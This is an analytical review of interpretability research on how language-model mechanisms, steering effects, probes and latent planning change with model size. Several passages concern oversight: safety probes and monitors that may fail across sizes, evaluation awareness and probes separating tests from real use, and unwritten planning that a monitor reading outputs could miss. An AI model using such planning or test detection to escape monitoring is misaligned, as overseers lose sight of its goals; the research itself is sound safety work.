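Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an account in which learning is abrupt in detail and smooth overall. A model learns many separate skills, which they call quanta, and each is either learned or not. Models learn the most often useful skills first, and the share of text that needs the kth skill falls as a power law:

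pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

A model with the first n skills still makes avoidable errors on text that needs the others. Adding up those shares gives the loss above its floor:

L(n) − L∞ ∝ Σ pₖ over k > n ∝ n^−α (approximately)

If every skill takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters learns about N/C of them, and its avoidable loss falls as N^−α. A smooth scaling law can therefore arise from many skills that are each acquired suddenly.

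The researchers confirmed that this can happen in small networks trained on 500 parity problems of varying frequency. Each problem went from unsolved to solved at around a particular network size, while the average loss fell smoothly. In the Pythia models, they measured an exponent of about 0.083 for the fall in loss with model size. At that rate, doubling a model's size would double its number of skills but lower the loss by only about 6%, so a single new skill would barely change the loss.

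The pattern was less clear for individual tokens in real text. For some, the loss dropped at one model size, as it would if the prediction depended on one skill. Most improved at several sizes, which Michaud and colleagues attribute to several skills contributing to the same prediction. They concede that it may be simpler to treat such tokens as improving continuously, and that the sharp drops could be noise, because they trained only one model of each size.

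Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They trained 60 models of about 400M to 6B parameters on 10 billion tokens each and fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token as models grew:

ℓ(M) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ[1 − σ(λ(M − τ))]

M is model size, measured as computation per token, and σ is the standard S-curve from 0 to 1. Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its steepness, and τ is the model size at its centre. The drops had similar shapes, and the spread of τ across tokens was enough to reconstruct the slope of the overall loss curve. This is good evidence that smooth overall curves come from localized improvements. It doesn't show that skills are all-or-nothing, because an S-curve is smooth.

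The gradual and abrupt views can therefore both be correct at different levels of description. The parts of a circuit can develop smoothly, the complete circuit can start working abruptly, and performance on a task that needs many circuits can rise smoothly. Refusal, for instance, might improve steadily on average while the ability to recognize one kind of harmful request appears suddenly. This example is speculative because none of these studies examined refusal.

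*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the quantisation account leaves out dependencies between skills. Such dependencies made the induction circuit appear suddenly. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the account accurately predicts the effect of model size on loss but usually underestimates the effect of longer training.

### Extrapolating from small models

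If skills appear in order of usefulness, their frequency in the training text should predict the model size at which each one emerges. With the Pythia exponent, the formula implies that a skill needed a tenth as often requires a model about 8.4 times as large. But nobody has a reliable list of skills and their frequencies. The account also concerns pretraining, whereas developers add much of a model's refusal behaviour later.

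There is direct evidence for a different kind of extrapolation, from how small models respond to a change of training data to how larger ones do. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of 40M to 760M parameters on ten datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. Datasets that helped or hurt a 57M model generally did the same to the 760M model, which used 175 times as much compute. This held even on some tasks where the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing, so their losses contained information that was not visible in their accuracy. The match was weaker for the 40M models on two question-answering sets. The experiment compared only outputs, and models can respond similarly to a change of data without sharing a mechanism.

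Trends in probe performance vary much more. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses an exponent to describe how probes improve with model size, and this exponent ranges from 0.04 to 0.63 across tasks, model families and types of probe. If a probe's loss is proportional to model size raised to the negative of that exponent, a tenfold larger model would reduce the loss by 9% at the lowest exponent and 77% at the highest. A smooth trend for one property in one family therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate for another property or family.

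All these forecasts assume that larger models keep the mechanisms of smaller ones and add to them. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that scaling might instead completely change what a network learns.

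## The case that size reorganises mechanisms

On the third view, two models in a family can behave alike while relying on different components or layers, or while one relies on a few components and the other on many. A safety tool built on one size may therefore fail on another. For example, a monitor trained on a particular layer of a 1.5B model may find no useful signal at the same relative depth in a 70B model.

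### What "the same mechanism" could mean

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which mechanisms in two models can correspond. For the heads that complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", they would look like this:

- Function: removing the heads stops either model from naming Mary.
- Position: in both models, the heads sit about halfway through the layers.
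- Development: in both, they form after about 2 billion training tokens.
- Relations: in both, they depend on earlier heads that detect the repeated "John".
- Configuration: in both, their weights have a similar geometric arrangement.

Trott regards only the first axis, function, as strictly necessary. Reorganisation then means that function matches across sizes but at least one other axis does not. The circuits that Tigges and colleagues compared across Pythia sizes matched in function and relations, whereas the reported shift in the depth of evaluation awareness (a model's internal information about whether it is being tested) is a mismatch in position. The configurational axis is largely unexplored. In a later essay, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott reports knowing of no work on it, even for induction heads.

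To try out the scheme, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models from 14M to 410M, with nine random seeds at each size. The heads appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in nearly every run, and slightly earlier in the larger models. Their layer varied much more. Even among the 14M models, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. A move of a layer or two between sizes is therefore weak evidence of reorganisation, because a new seed can produce one too. (Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they do to the output.)

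### A change of mechanism within Pythia

The best evidence for reorganisation comes from few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, such as "hot, cold; tall, short; big, ___". An induction head can help by finding and copying earlier tokens. Function-vector heads instead produce a combined output that encodes the task itself ("give the opposite"). Adding that output to another run can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

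Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models, including seven Pythia sizes from 70M to 6.9B. They removed selected heads by replacing each head's output with its average, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks. Many heads score fairly high on both functions, so Yin and Steinhardt also removed the top induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and did the reverse. At 70M, the two kinds mattered about equally. Above 1B, removing induction heads this way reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially.

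Models throughout this size range can learn from few-shot examples, but the heads that support this ability change with size. Induction-head scores were similar at every size, so measuring them would not have revealed the change. A similar shift occurs during training, when many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads and then lost that behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head shift in the opposite direction.

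Size may not be the whole explanation. The scores of function-vector heads showed no clear trend with model size, and the highest were in the 1B and 1.4B models, where each head is unusually wide for the size of the model. The result also depends on how learning from context is measured. Olsson and colleagues used the fall in prediction error later in a text, and on that measure induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345M.

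### Grouped-query attention

Another study attributes differences in how models organise circuits mainly to the design of their attention layers. In standard multi-head attention, each head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position up to it. The match between the query and each key sets the attention weight for that position, and the values are the information the head brings in. While generating text, a model must store the keys and values of all earlier tokens for every head.

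Grouped-query attention saves memory by making several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head. With h query heads and n KV heads, each KV head serves r = h/n of them, and query head i computes

Attnᵢ = softmax(Qᵢ K_gᵀ / √d) V_g,  where g = ⌊i/r⌋

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the width of a head, and g is the group's index. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 KV heads in each layer, so it stores a seventh as many keys and values as it would if each query head had its own. Zeroing one KV head's values therefore zeroes the outputs of the seven query heads that share it.

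### Pythia and Qwen2.5 compared

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The models did three tasks: indirect object identification (the task about Mary and John), continuing a repeating sequence of random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh ranked the attention heads by importance and removed them in that order until the model had lost 80% of its performance. For factual recall, Venkatesh tested each model on the facts it knew and, separately, on the facts that all three models in its family knew.

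| Model | Names | Repeated tokens | Facts the model knew | Facts the family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

(Pythia-160M could not do the repeated-token task, so it had no circuit to damage.)

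Within Qwen2.5, the layer containing the most important heads also changed with size. For the name task, they were in the last layer at 0.5B and in the first, layer 0, at 1.5B and 7B. For factual recall, they were in layer 4 at 0.5B and in layer 0 at the larger sizes. With the attention heads of layer 0 removed, the 0.5B model lost 36% of its accuracy on factual recall, the 1.5B model lost 97% and the 7B model lost 93%. The 1.5B model's accuracy fell from about 61% to 1.7%. Venkatesh calls this a discrete phase transition, in which recall comes to depend on a single bottleneck above some critical size.

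Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts a circuit's concentration better than parameter count does. Most deployed frontier models use grouped-query attention or something similar, so they might be easier to analyse than researchers expect. This is an extrapolation from models with at most 7B parameters and from tasks unrelated to safety.

### Problems with the comparison

The paper gives two different numbers of ablations for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The number is one in the results table and in one sentence of the text, but eight in another sentence. If the true number is one, recall was already as concentrated at 0.5B as at 7B, and only its location changed. Another result in the paper makes eight more likely. Removing layers 0 and 4 together left the model with 12.7% accuracy. If that is a share of all the facts tested, as the paper's other accuracies are, the damage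 was about 77%, and removing a single head is unlikely to have done more damage than removing two whole layers.

The counts for the two families also use different units. Each ablation in Qwen2.5 removes a KV head along with six or seven query heads, so the six ablations in the repeated-token task could remove up to 36 query heads in the 1.5B model. The same task in Pythia-1.4B required removing only 22. Counted in query heads, Qwen2.5's circuit for that task may be no more concentrated than Pythia's. The gap in factual recall is too large for the difference in units to explain.

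Within Pythia, the trend depends on how it is measured. On facts known to the whole family, the number of heads ablated goes from 135 to 50 to 93 as the models grow, but as a share of each model's heads it falls from 94% to 13% to 9%. On the facts each model knew, the number falls steadily from 135 to 4. Venkatesh reads the difference between the two sets as a sign that Pythia's circuits change with the difficulty of the fact, while Qwen2.5's do not. Because of this difference, the same three models could also be used to show that concentration either grows or shrinks with size. The measure matters on the name task too. Venkatesh notes that the top head moves deeper as Pythia grows, from layer 8 to 12 to 16, but its relative depth falls from 0.67 to 0.5 and then stays there.

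The comparison covers three sizes per family, with one training run of each, so the evidence for the transition comes from one model below it and two above. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and recipe. The factual prompts differed too, with plain sentences for Pythia and questions for Qwen2.5. Grouped-query attention is an especially poor explanation for the change within Qwen2.5, because all three sizes have it and the 0.5B and 1.5B models have the same number of KV heads per layer.

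Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) test this more directly in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, because their models include Llama 3, which also uses grouped-query attention. They blocked attention or the MLPs over five layers at a time, at the last token of the fact's subject. Recall depended mainly on early attention in most Qwen2.5 models, but on early MLPs in Llama 1B and 8B. They conclude that the type of attention cannot by itself explain where recall happens. Llama 3B depended on early attention, so the location of recall did not follow size either.

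Their results also complicate the idea that layer 0 is a bottleneck. When they corrupted the subject of a fact and then restored single parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B to their normal state, restoring attention helped mainly in the fourth layer. In another test, keeping the most important MLP layers corrupted removed 84% of the recovered performance, while doing the same for attention removed 8%. Venkatesh ablated only attention heads and so could not have found a mechanism in the MLPs.

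### What damage to layer 0 means

Removing layer 0 may disrupt the processing of any text, in which case the loss of factual recall is weak evidence about how recall works. This is an inference, but Venkatesh's controls do not rule it out. Venkatesh removed heads in other layers and tested the same tasks, which shows that layer 0 is unusually important, but did not test the model on unrelated text after removing layer 0.

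Some of Venkatesh's own results point towards general damage. In both larger Qwen2.5 models, the heads most important for naming Mary share a KV head with those most important for recalling facts. Both tasks require the model to read the prompt, but they have little else in common. Early layers do much of that reading. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that the first stage of processing in all the models they studied combines neighbouring tokens into larger units. In Llama 2 7B, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found that attention and the MLP in layer 1 assemble word pieces into words.

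*Spectral Probe-Circuits* includes the missing control, a measurement of loss on ordinary text, for a different model and task. Removing four selected heads in layer 0 reduced accuracy on the task from 84% to 15%, and removing all 16 reduced it to 13%. Loss on ordinary text rose from 1.71 to 1.82 with four heads removed, but to 3.96 with all 16 removed. Removing the four heads was therefore fairly specific to the task, while removing all 16 damaged the model in general.

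Even if removing certain heads harms a task more than removing random heads does, those heads may not be specific to that task. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, identified the five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal most harmed a copying task. Four were in the first two layers. Removing the five did far more harm than removing random heads, including random heads from the same layers. But it also harmed an unrelated arithmetic task, and in a larger repeat the extra harm to copying was no greater than chance could explain.

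Even if the damage in Qwen2.5 is general, something changed between 0.5B and 1.5B, since the smaller model lost much less. The larger models may depend more on their first layer for everything.

### Stretched or reorganised

Broader comparisons of Qwen2.5 models suggest that larger models process information in much the same order as smaller ones. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) trained a linear map from each layer of the 1.5B model to each layer of the 14B model, and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's activations. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. The 1.5B model has 28 layers and the 14B model has 48, and Csordás and colleagues describe the larger model as a stretched-out version of the smaller one that takes smaller steps.

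In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) looked for the point where layers switch, on average, from erasing information in the residual stream to strengthening information already there. In the chat models, on a test of everyday reasoning, this switch came 61% of the way through the layers at 1.5B, 64% at 7B, 58% at 14B and 69% at 32B.

Neither study directly contradicts Venkatesh, because both start at 1.5B, above the reported transition. They are also too coarse to rule out a change in one circuit, since a few heads could take over a task from others without much effect on how well one model's layers predict another's. Yin and Steinhardt report this kind of change. Their result is better evidence for reorganisation than the transition in Qwen2.5, because it covers more sizes and controls for the overlap between the two mechanisms.

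### An early attempt at 70B

To show that a frontier model had reorganised a mechanism, researchers would have to find the mechanism in that model and work out what its parts do. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at this kind of analysis, studying how Google DeepMind's 70B Chinchilla model picks the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. The 70B model scored 68%, while the 1B and 7B Chinchilla models scored 25% and 26%, close to chance. The 7B model reached 32% when scored on the text of the answers, so it had some of the knowledge but could not turn it into a letter. The researchers thought the ability probably appeared only in the 70B model because such questions are rare in the training data.

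The standard methods worked at this size. Of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. Transferring only these 45 components' activations from one question to another recovered most of the model's performance on the first question. Some of the heads attended to the letter of the correct answer and copied it to the output.

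What these heads respond to was harder to establish. The team could compress the signal the heads use to select a letter to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that it represented "the Nth item in a list". If so, the compressed signal should work equally well with other labels. When random letters replaced A to D, it recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, and the model did badly. The signal represented partly the position in a list and partly the letters themselves. Heads in two models could therefore both fit the description "attends to the correct letter" but behave differently when the labels change.

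## When a trend with size comes from the measurement

The abrupt, gradual and reorganising views all rest on comparisons between model sizes, and an unfair comparison can produce a trend by itself. If the same steering vector pushes a 1B model weakly and an 8B model strongly, the larger model will look easier to steer even if their mechanisms are alike. Steering is a good test case because published trends differ on whether it gets easier or harder with size.

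### Opposite trends in Llama 2 and Pythia

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the chat versions of Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B towards and away from refusal. Each test item was a dangerous request with two possible answers, such as a refusal and an offer of tips for stealing money. At every layer, they used the difference between the model's mean activations for the two answers as a refusal direction. They added this direction at one layer at a time and recorded how much the model's choice of answer changed.

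Steering had less effect in the larger models. For the peak effect y in a model of x billion parameters, they fitted

y = 0.081 + 2.4 exp(−0.42x)

The formula gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so nearly all of the decline falls between the two smaller models. It has three constants, and a curve with three constants can usually pass exactly through three points. With only three model sizes, a good fit is therefore no evidence that the curve is right, and a power law plus a constant would fit just as well. If y is a change in probability, the formula also fails for models below about 2.3B, where it predicts an impossible change of more than 1.

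Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it, but they didn't test this. They took the best result from a sweep of every layer, 32 in the 7B model and 80 in the 70B model. Having more layers to choose from would tend to raise the larger model's score, so the sweep can't explain the decline. The strength of the vector might explain it, because the team scaled the vector to the average length of the differences between the paired answers, and those differences may be smaller relative to the residual stream in the 70B model.

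*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found the opposite trend in five Pythia models. Adding a difference-of-means vector raised the probability of a target word by an average of 0.011 at 160M and 0.037 at 6.9B. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, but levelled off between 2.8B and 6.9B. These experiments used a different model family, different concepts and a different score, so they don't refute the result for refusal in Llama 2, but they do show that a steering trend from one family and one behaviour is weak evidence for a general law.

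### Why a fixed coefficient is a different dose

When steering adds αd to the residual stream h, the size of the change relative to what is already there is

α‖d‖ / ‖h‖

where ‖·‖ is a vector's length. Transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it, so this ratio matters more than α alone. Adding a vector of length 10 changes a stream of length 50 much more than one of length 400.

*Angular Steering* (2025) reports that activation length grows exponentially with depth in every model it tested, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Activation length also differs between models. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), changing the tense of a model's output required steering coefficients of 5 to 25 in a Llama 8B model and 100 to 250 in a Qwen 7B model, which generally has longer activations. Tested only up to a coefficient of 25, the Qwen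 model would look unsteerable, although the two models are almost the same size.

Steering too strongly can also hide an effect. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) examined 50 behaviours and found that trait expression first rises with steering strength and then falls. At the same strength, a small model might be past its peak while a larger one has not yet reached its own.

### The apparent rise across Qwen3

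In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested how much such choices matter in 17 models from five families, ranging from 0.6B to 72B parameters. Their main comparison used the five Qwen3 base models from 0.6B to 14B. For each concept, such as Paris, they computed a difference-in-means direction between sentences about the concept and neutral sentences.

The first method added the raw vector with a fixed coefficient at a fixed layer and measured the probability of the target's first token. The effect rose at every step from 0.6B to 14B, as if an ability emerged with size, but the relative strength of the intervention also varied between models. The ratio ‖d‖/‖h‖ ranged from 0.12 to 0.27, in no consistent order with size, so the same coefficient changed the residual stream more than twice as much in some models as in others.

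To give each model an equal dose by this measure, Wu and colleagues used

h′ = h + c‖h‖d

where d now has length one. With c = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as the residual stream, whatever the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, this dose of the Paris direction moved a short story about morning coffee to a Parisian street with a view of the Eiffel Tower. At c = 0.35, the model wrote little except "Parisian" and "Paris France" over and over.

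They also changed the score to the log-probability of words for the target minus that of words for a matched control, such as Tokyo when the target was Paris. A concept passed if its own direction raised this difference, the control's direction reversed it, and random directions did neither.

Wu and colleagues first set the layer and strength by hand, using the layer two-thirds of the way through the model and a strength of c = 1. They then tried three layers and five strengths on 18 of 24 concepts and measured the effect of the best combination on the other six, rotating the groups until every concept had been held out for testing.

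| Qwen3 model | Concepts passing, settings fixed by hand | Concepts passing, settings chosen on other concepts | Average effect, settings chosen on other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| 4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| 14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

With settings fixed by hand, steering seems to collapse in most of the larger models, the reverse of the rise in raw units. With held-out selection, every model did best about 80% of the way through its layers, so the hand-picked layer had been too early for all of them. (Wu and colleagues also moved from 8 concepts to 24 between the two methods, which would make the second set of results steadier anyway.)

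The average effect in the last column rises by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% interval of −0.11 to +0.73. The interval includes zero, so the apparent rise is no longer statistically detectable.

Unequal doses were only part of the cause. Wu and colleagues also kept the new score and varied the other choices separately. Even raw vectors at a fixed layer then gave no significant trend, with a slope of +0.22 and an interval of −0.02 to +0.62. The original rise appeared only when raw units, fixed settings and first-token probability were used together. The choice of score therefore affected the trend, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued for emergent abilities.

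### No detected trend is not proof of no trend

The Qwen3 result is compatible with a real increase. Model size doubles about 4.5 times from 0.6B to 14B, so a slope of 0.73 per doubling would add 3.3 to an effect that averages 12 across the five models. Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a slope of about 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

The true uncertainty is probably larger than the reported interval. That interval comes from repeatedly resampling the 24 concepts, so it measures how much the slope depends on the choice of concepts, but not how much it would change if Alibaba trained the same five models again. An ordinary regression through the five averages, with each model as one observation, gives almost the same slope but an interval of about −3.7 to +4.3, which is wide enough to include both a steep rise and a steep fall.

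One of their own results supports this. When they repeated the normalised, held-out analysis with three test prompts per concept instead of six, the interval became eight times as wide, running from −2.87 to +4.05. They attribute this to the smaller number of prompts, but halving the number of prompts should widen an interval by a factor of about 1.4 at most.

The smaller steering effects measured in the largest models may come from a coarser search. The average effect was 4.9 in Qwen3-32B, lower than in any smaller Qwen3 model, and it fell from 11.0 in Llama 3.1 8B to 4.5 in the 70B version. For models of 24B and above, Wu and colleagues tried only two layers and three strengths, so they were more likely to miss the best setting. These results are therefore weaker support for Ali and colleagues than they appear. Wu and colleagues conclude only that steering still works at these sizes.

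### What counts as an equal dose

One reasonable way to define an equal dose is to match the length of the added vector to that of the residual stream. Another is to use the natural contrast as the unit, meaning the average difference between the two sets of examples that define the direction. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steered a vision-language model with a direction for frightening scenes, found residual streams of length 244 to 391 and contrasts of length 33 to 59 in the layers it used. A vector as long as the residual stream was about seven times as long as the natural contrast, far beyond anything in the data.

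If the ratio between the two units changes with model size, a trend can appear in one unit and not the other. Ali and colleagues used roughly one natural contrast, as did Billa, so a different choice of unit alone can't explain their disagreement.

Even pushes of equal length can have very different effects. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, changed activations in six models of 1.7B to 9B parameters while keeping their length constant. Small changes had little effect on later layers, and the size of the effect depended on the direction of the change. By one measure of the change in output, the most sensitive directions had about 70 times the effect of the least sensitive. A particular push might therefore have less effect on a larger model even if that model represents the concept at least as well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge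 this limit of their method.

A layer's average activation length can also be misleading. According to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), activation lengths at most layers vary much more from prompt to prompt in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen. A steering vector scaled to the layer's average would be too strong for some Gemma prompts and too weak for others. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this by scaling the vector separately at each token.

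A third definition sets the steering dose by its side effects. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, looked for the strength that changed a behaviour most while lowering scores on three general tests by no more than a set number of percentage points. Raj then tested the chosen layer and strength, unchanged, on new questions. With a limit of 1 point, 37.5% of the chosen settings held up, compared with 72.7% for a limit of 3 points. Raj studied four models with 7B to 8B parameters, but the same approach could show whether larger models allow stronger steering before their general performance drops.

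### Checks for any comparison by size

Researchers make similar choices when they use probes, ablations and circuit searches. Six checks guard against the most likely false trends:

- Equal dose: give every model an intervention of the same strength by a stated definition, and see whether the trend holds under another definition.
- Held-out choice of layer: choose the layer and strength on some examples and report the effect on others.
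- Equal search: try the same number of layers and strengths in each model, or measure how much the search itself adds to the score.
- Probe controls: compare the probe with one built from meaningless labels, rule out simple differences in the text, and check that every model has enough labelled examples.
- Several prompts: repeat the comparison with different wordings and report all the results.
- Several training runs: compare the difference between sizes with the difference between runs of the same size. If there is only one run per size, treat each model as a single observation.

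Deeper models are more likely to show an effect in at least one layer by chance. Suppose each layer has a 5% chance of showing an effect by luck and the layers are independent. At least one layer would then show an effect in 76% of 28-layer models and 96% of 64-layer models, the depths of the smallest and largest standard Qwen3 models. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real difference is smaller, but a chance effect is still more likely in the larger model.

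*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced control tasks for probes, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them, so a good probe should do well on the real task and badly on the control. This matters when comparing models of different sizes because larger models have a wider residual stream, which gives a probe more parameters to fit.

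A probe can pass a random-label test and still detect something other than what it was meant to measure. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes separated three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, well above probes trained on shuffled labels. But the three sets of questions also had different formats, and this explained the whole result. If larger models represent formatting more clearly, such a probe would show a trend with size that has nothing to do with reasoning.

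The number of labels can also distort a trend. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* measured how many labels a probe for true and false statements needs to get halfway from chance to its best score. The probe needed 8,200 labels on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 240 on the 72B model. The paper's fitted formula predicts AUROCs of about 0.54 and 0.86 with 1,000 labels. With a million labels, the measured AUROCs were 0.82 and 0.94. The larger model does better either way, but the gap is 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.12 with a million. A researcher with 1,000 labels might conclude that the smallest model has almost no representation of truth.

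The choice of prompts can even reverse a trend with size. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to separate tests from real use in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as real use, then built a direction from each of the 36 pairs. Changing only the real-use wording moved the correlation between probe score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. The correlation was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

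Even with only four models, the slopes were not just noise, since for a given pair of wordings they were similar on separate halves of the test items. The models responded differently to different wordings, so more test items would not have helped. Noël estimates that ranking the models reliably would take about nine pairs of wordings if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. If they differ only as much as Noël measured in Qwen2.5, no number of wordings would be enough.

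## Planning ahead: does it begin at a certain size?

Language models write one token at a time, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, plans the rhyme in a couplet before writing the second line. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. According to Anthropic's own account of the work, the researchers had guessed that Claude wrote word by word, without much forethought.

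They also intervened on the features, with results summarised in *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026). Suppressing "rabbit" made the model end the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often, and also changed the words leading up to the rhyme ("His hunger was a powerful habit"). Injecting "green" could make the model end on that word, even though it doesn't rhyme. This evidence comes from a few examples in one closed model whose size Anthropic has not published, so it can't show at what size the ability begins.

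The question matters for safety because a model that plans without writing its plan down could pursue a goal that a monitor reading its output would miss. Hanna and Ameisen call this unwritten planning "latent planning" and looked for its beginnings in five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B.

### What counts as a plan

In the sentence about financial records, the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans here only if it meets two conditions:

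- Forward planning: a representation of "accountant", already present at "is", causes the model to write "accountant" two or more tokens later.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write "an", so that the noun will fit.

Backward planning is the harder condition to meet. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the model has not used "Austin" to select the word before it.

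In an older debate about why a model's activations contain information about later tokens, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished two explanations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. Under pre-caching, the model computes something now that it will need only later. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the information helps with the next token and happens to be useful afterwards too. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning can include cases of either kind. For example, a representation of "accountant" is useful immediately, because it decides between "a" and "an", but it also stands for a word that the model has yet to write.

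### "A" or "an" in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen tested five models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 of which call for "a". Claude 4 Sonnet generated the descriptions, and the researchers filtered them by hand and rewrote some. A model that doesn't plan could score 77% by always writing "a", so they measured accuracy on each article separately. All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The 0.6B and 1.7B models never wrote "an". Accuracy on the cases that needed "an" rose smoothly through 4B and 8B, and passed 80% at 14B.

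A second task used subtraction. If there were two cats and one went away, the model had to write "is" before "1", but most other sums needed "are". The two smallest models failed on "is", the 4B model got just under half right, and the 8B and 14B models got all right. A third task, in Spanish, required "el" or "la" before a noun. The models improved with size on "la", the less common article in the set, but none got more than 60% right. They had few active planning features on these sentences, perhaps because Qwen3 is weaker in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

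The small models could do the arithmetic in the subtraction task, but they failed it because the result did not affect their choice of verb. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number and wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". The 14B and 32B models were much less likely to give the right number after a wrong verb. After "is", they tended to write "1" even when the answer was larger.

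To find the mechanism, Hanna and Ameisen searched for transcoder features that were active at "is" and represented the upcoming noun. A feature qualified if it made the noun more likely, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. When a model had correctly written "an", setting these features to zero lowered the probability of "an". When it had wrongly written "a", multiplying the features by five sharply raised the probability of "an". This worked in the 4B and 8B models as well as the 14B model. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because "a" is the default and needs no plan.

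The repair shows that the connection from "accountant" to "an" already exists in a 4B model. It doesn't show how much the model ordinarily relies on the feature, because five times the usual strength is far outside normal operation.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the "accountant" feature simply raises the probability of "an" directly, with no intermediate step that could count as preparation. They repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, such as those that favour "an" over "a".

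The model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word because the phrase is so common, but this is less plausible for "is 1 dog left". A test in Chinese, where the word for counting horses differs from the one for counting birds, also suggests planning. Transferring planning features from one sentence to another produced the other sentence's counting word in 20% to 52% of cases, and the rate generally rose with model size. But the test used only ten sentences, and about half of the effect was direct.

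These mechanisms don't carry over to every context. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the same noun features in the middle of children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. They conclude that models acquire planning one kind of task at a time and have no general planning mechanism.

### Couplets and stories

An article comes right before its noun, but a rhyme may be eight or ten words away. Hanna and Ameisen gave each model the first lines of 985 couplets. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels alone count as a rhyme ("craze" and "page"). The smaller models rhymed less often.

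Most of the computation behind these rhymes happens late in the second line. The larger models show little sign of a plan when they begin that line. Near its end, features that detect the approaching line break cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it has to match. Boosting those features early made models other than the 0.6B one rhyme more than two words too soon.

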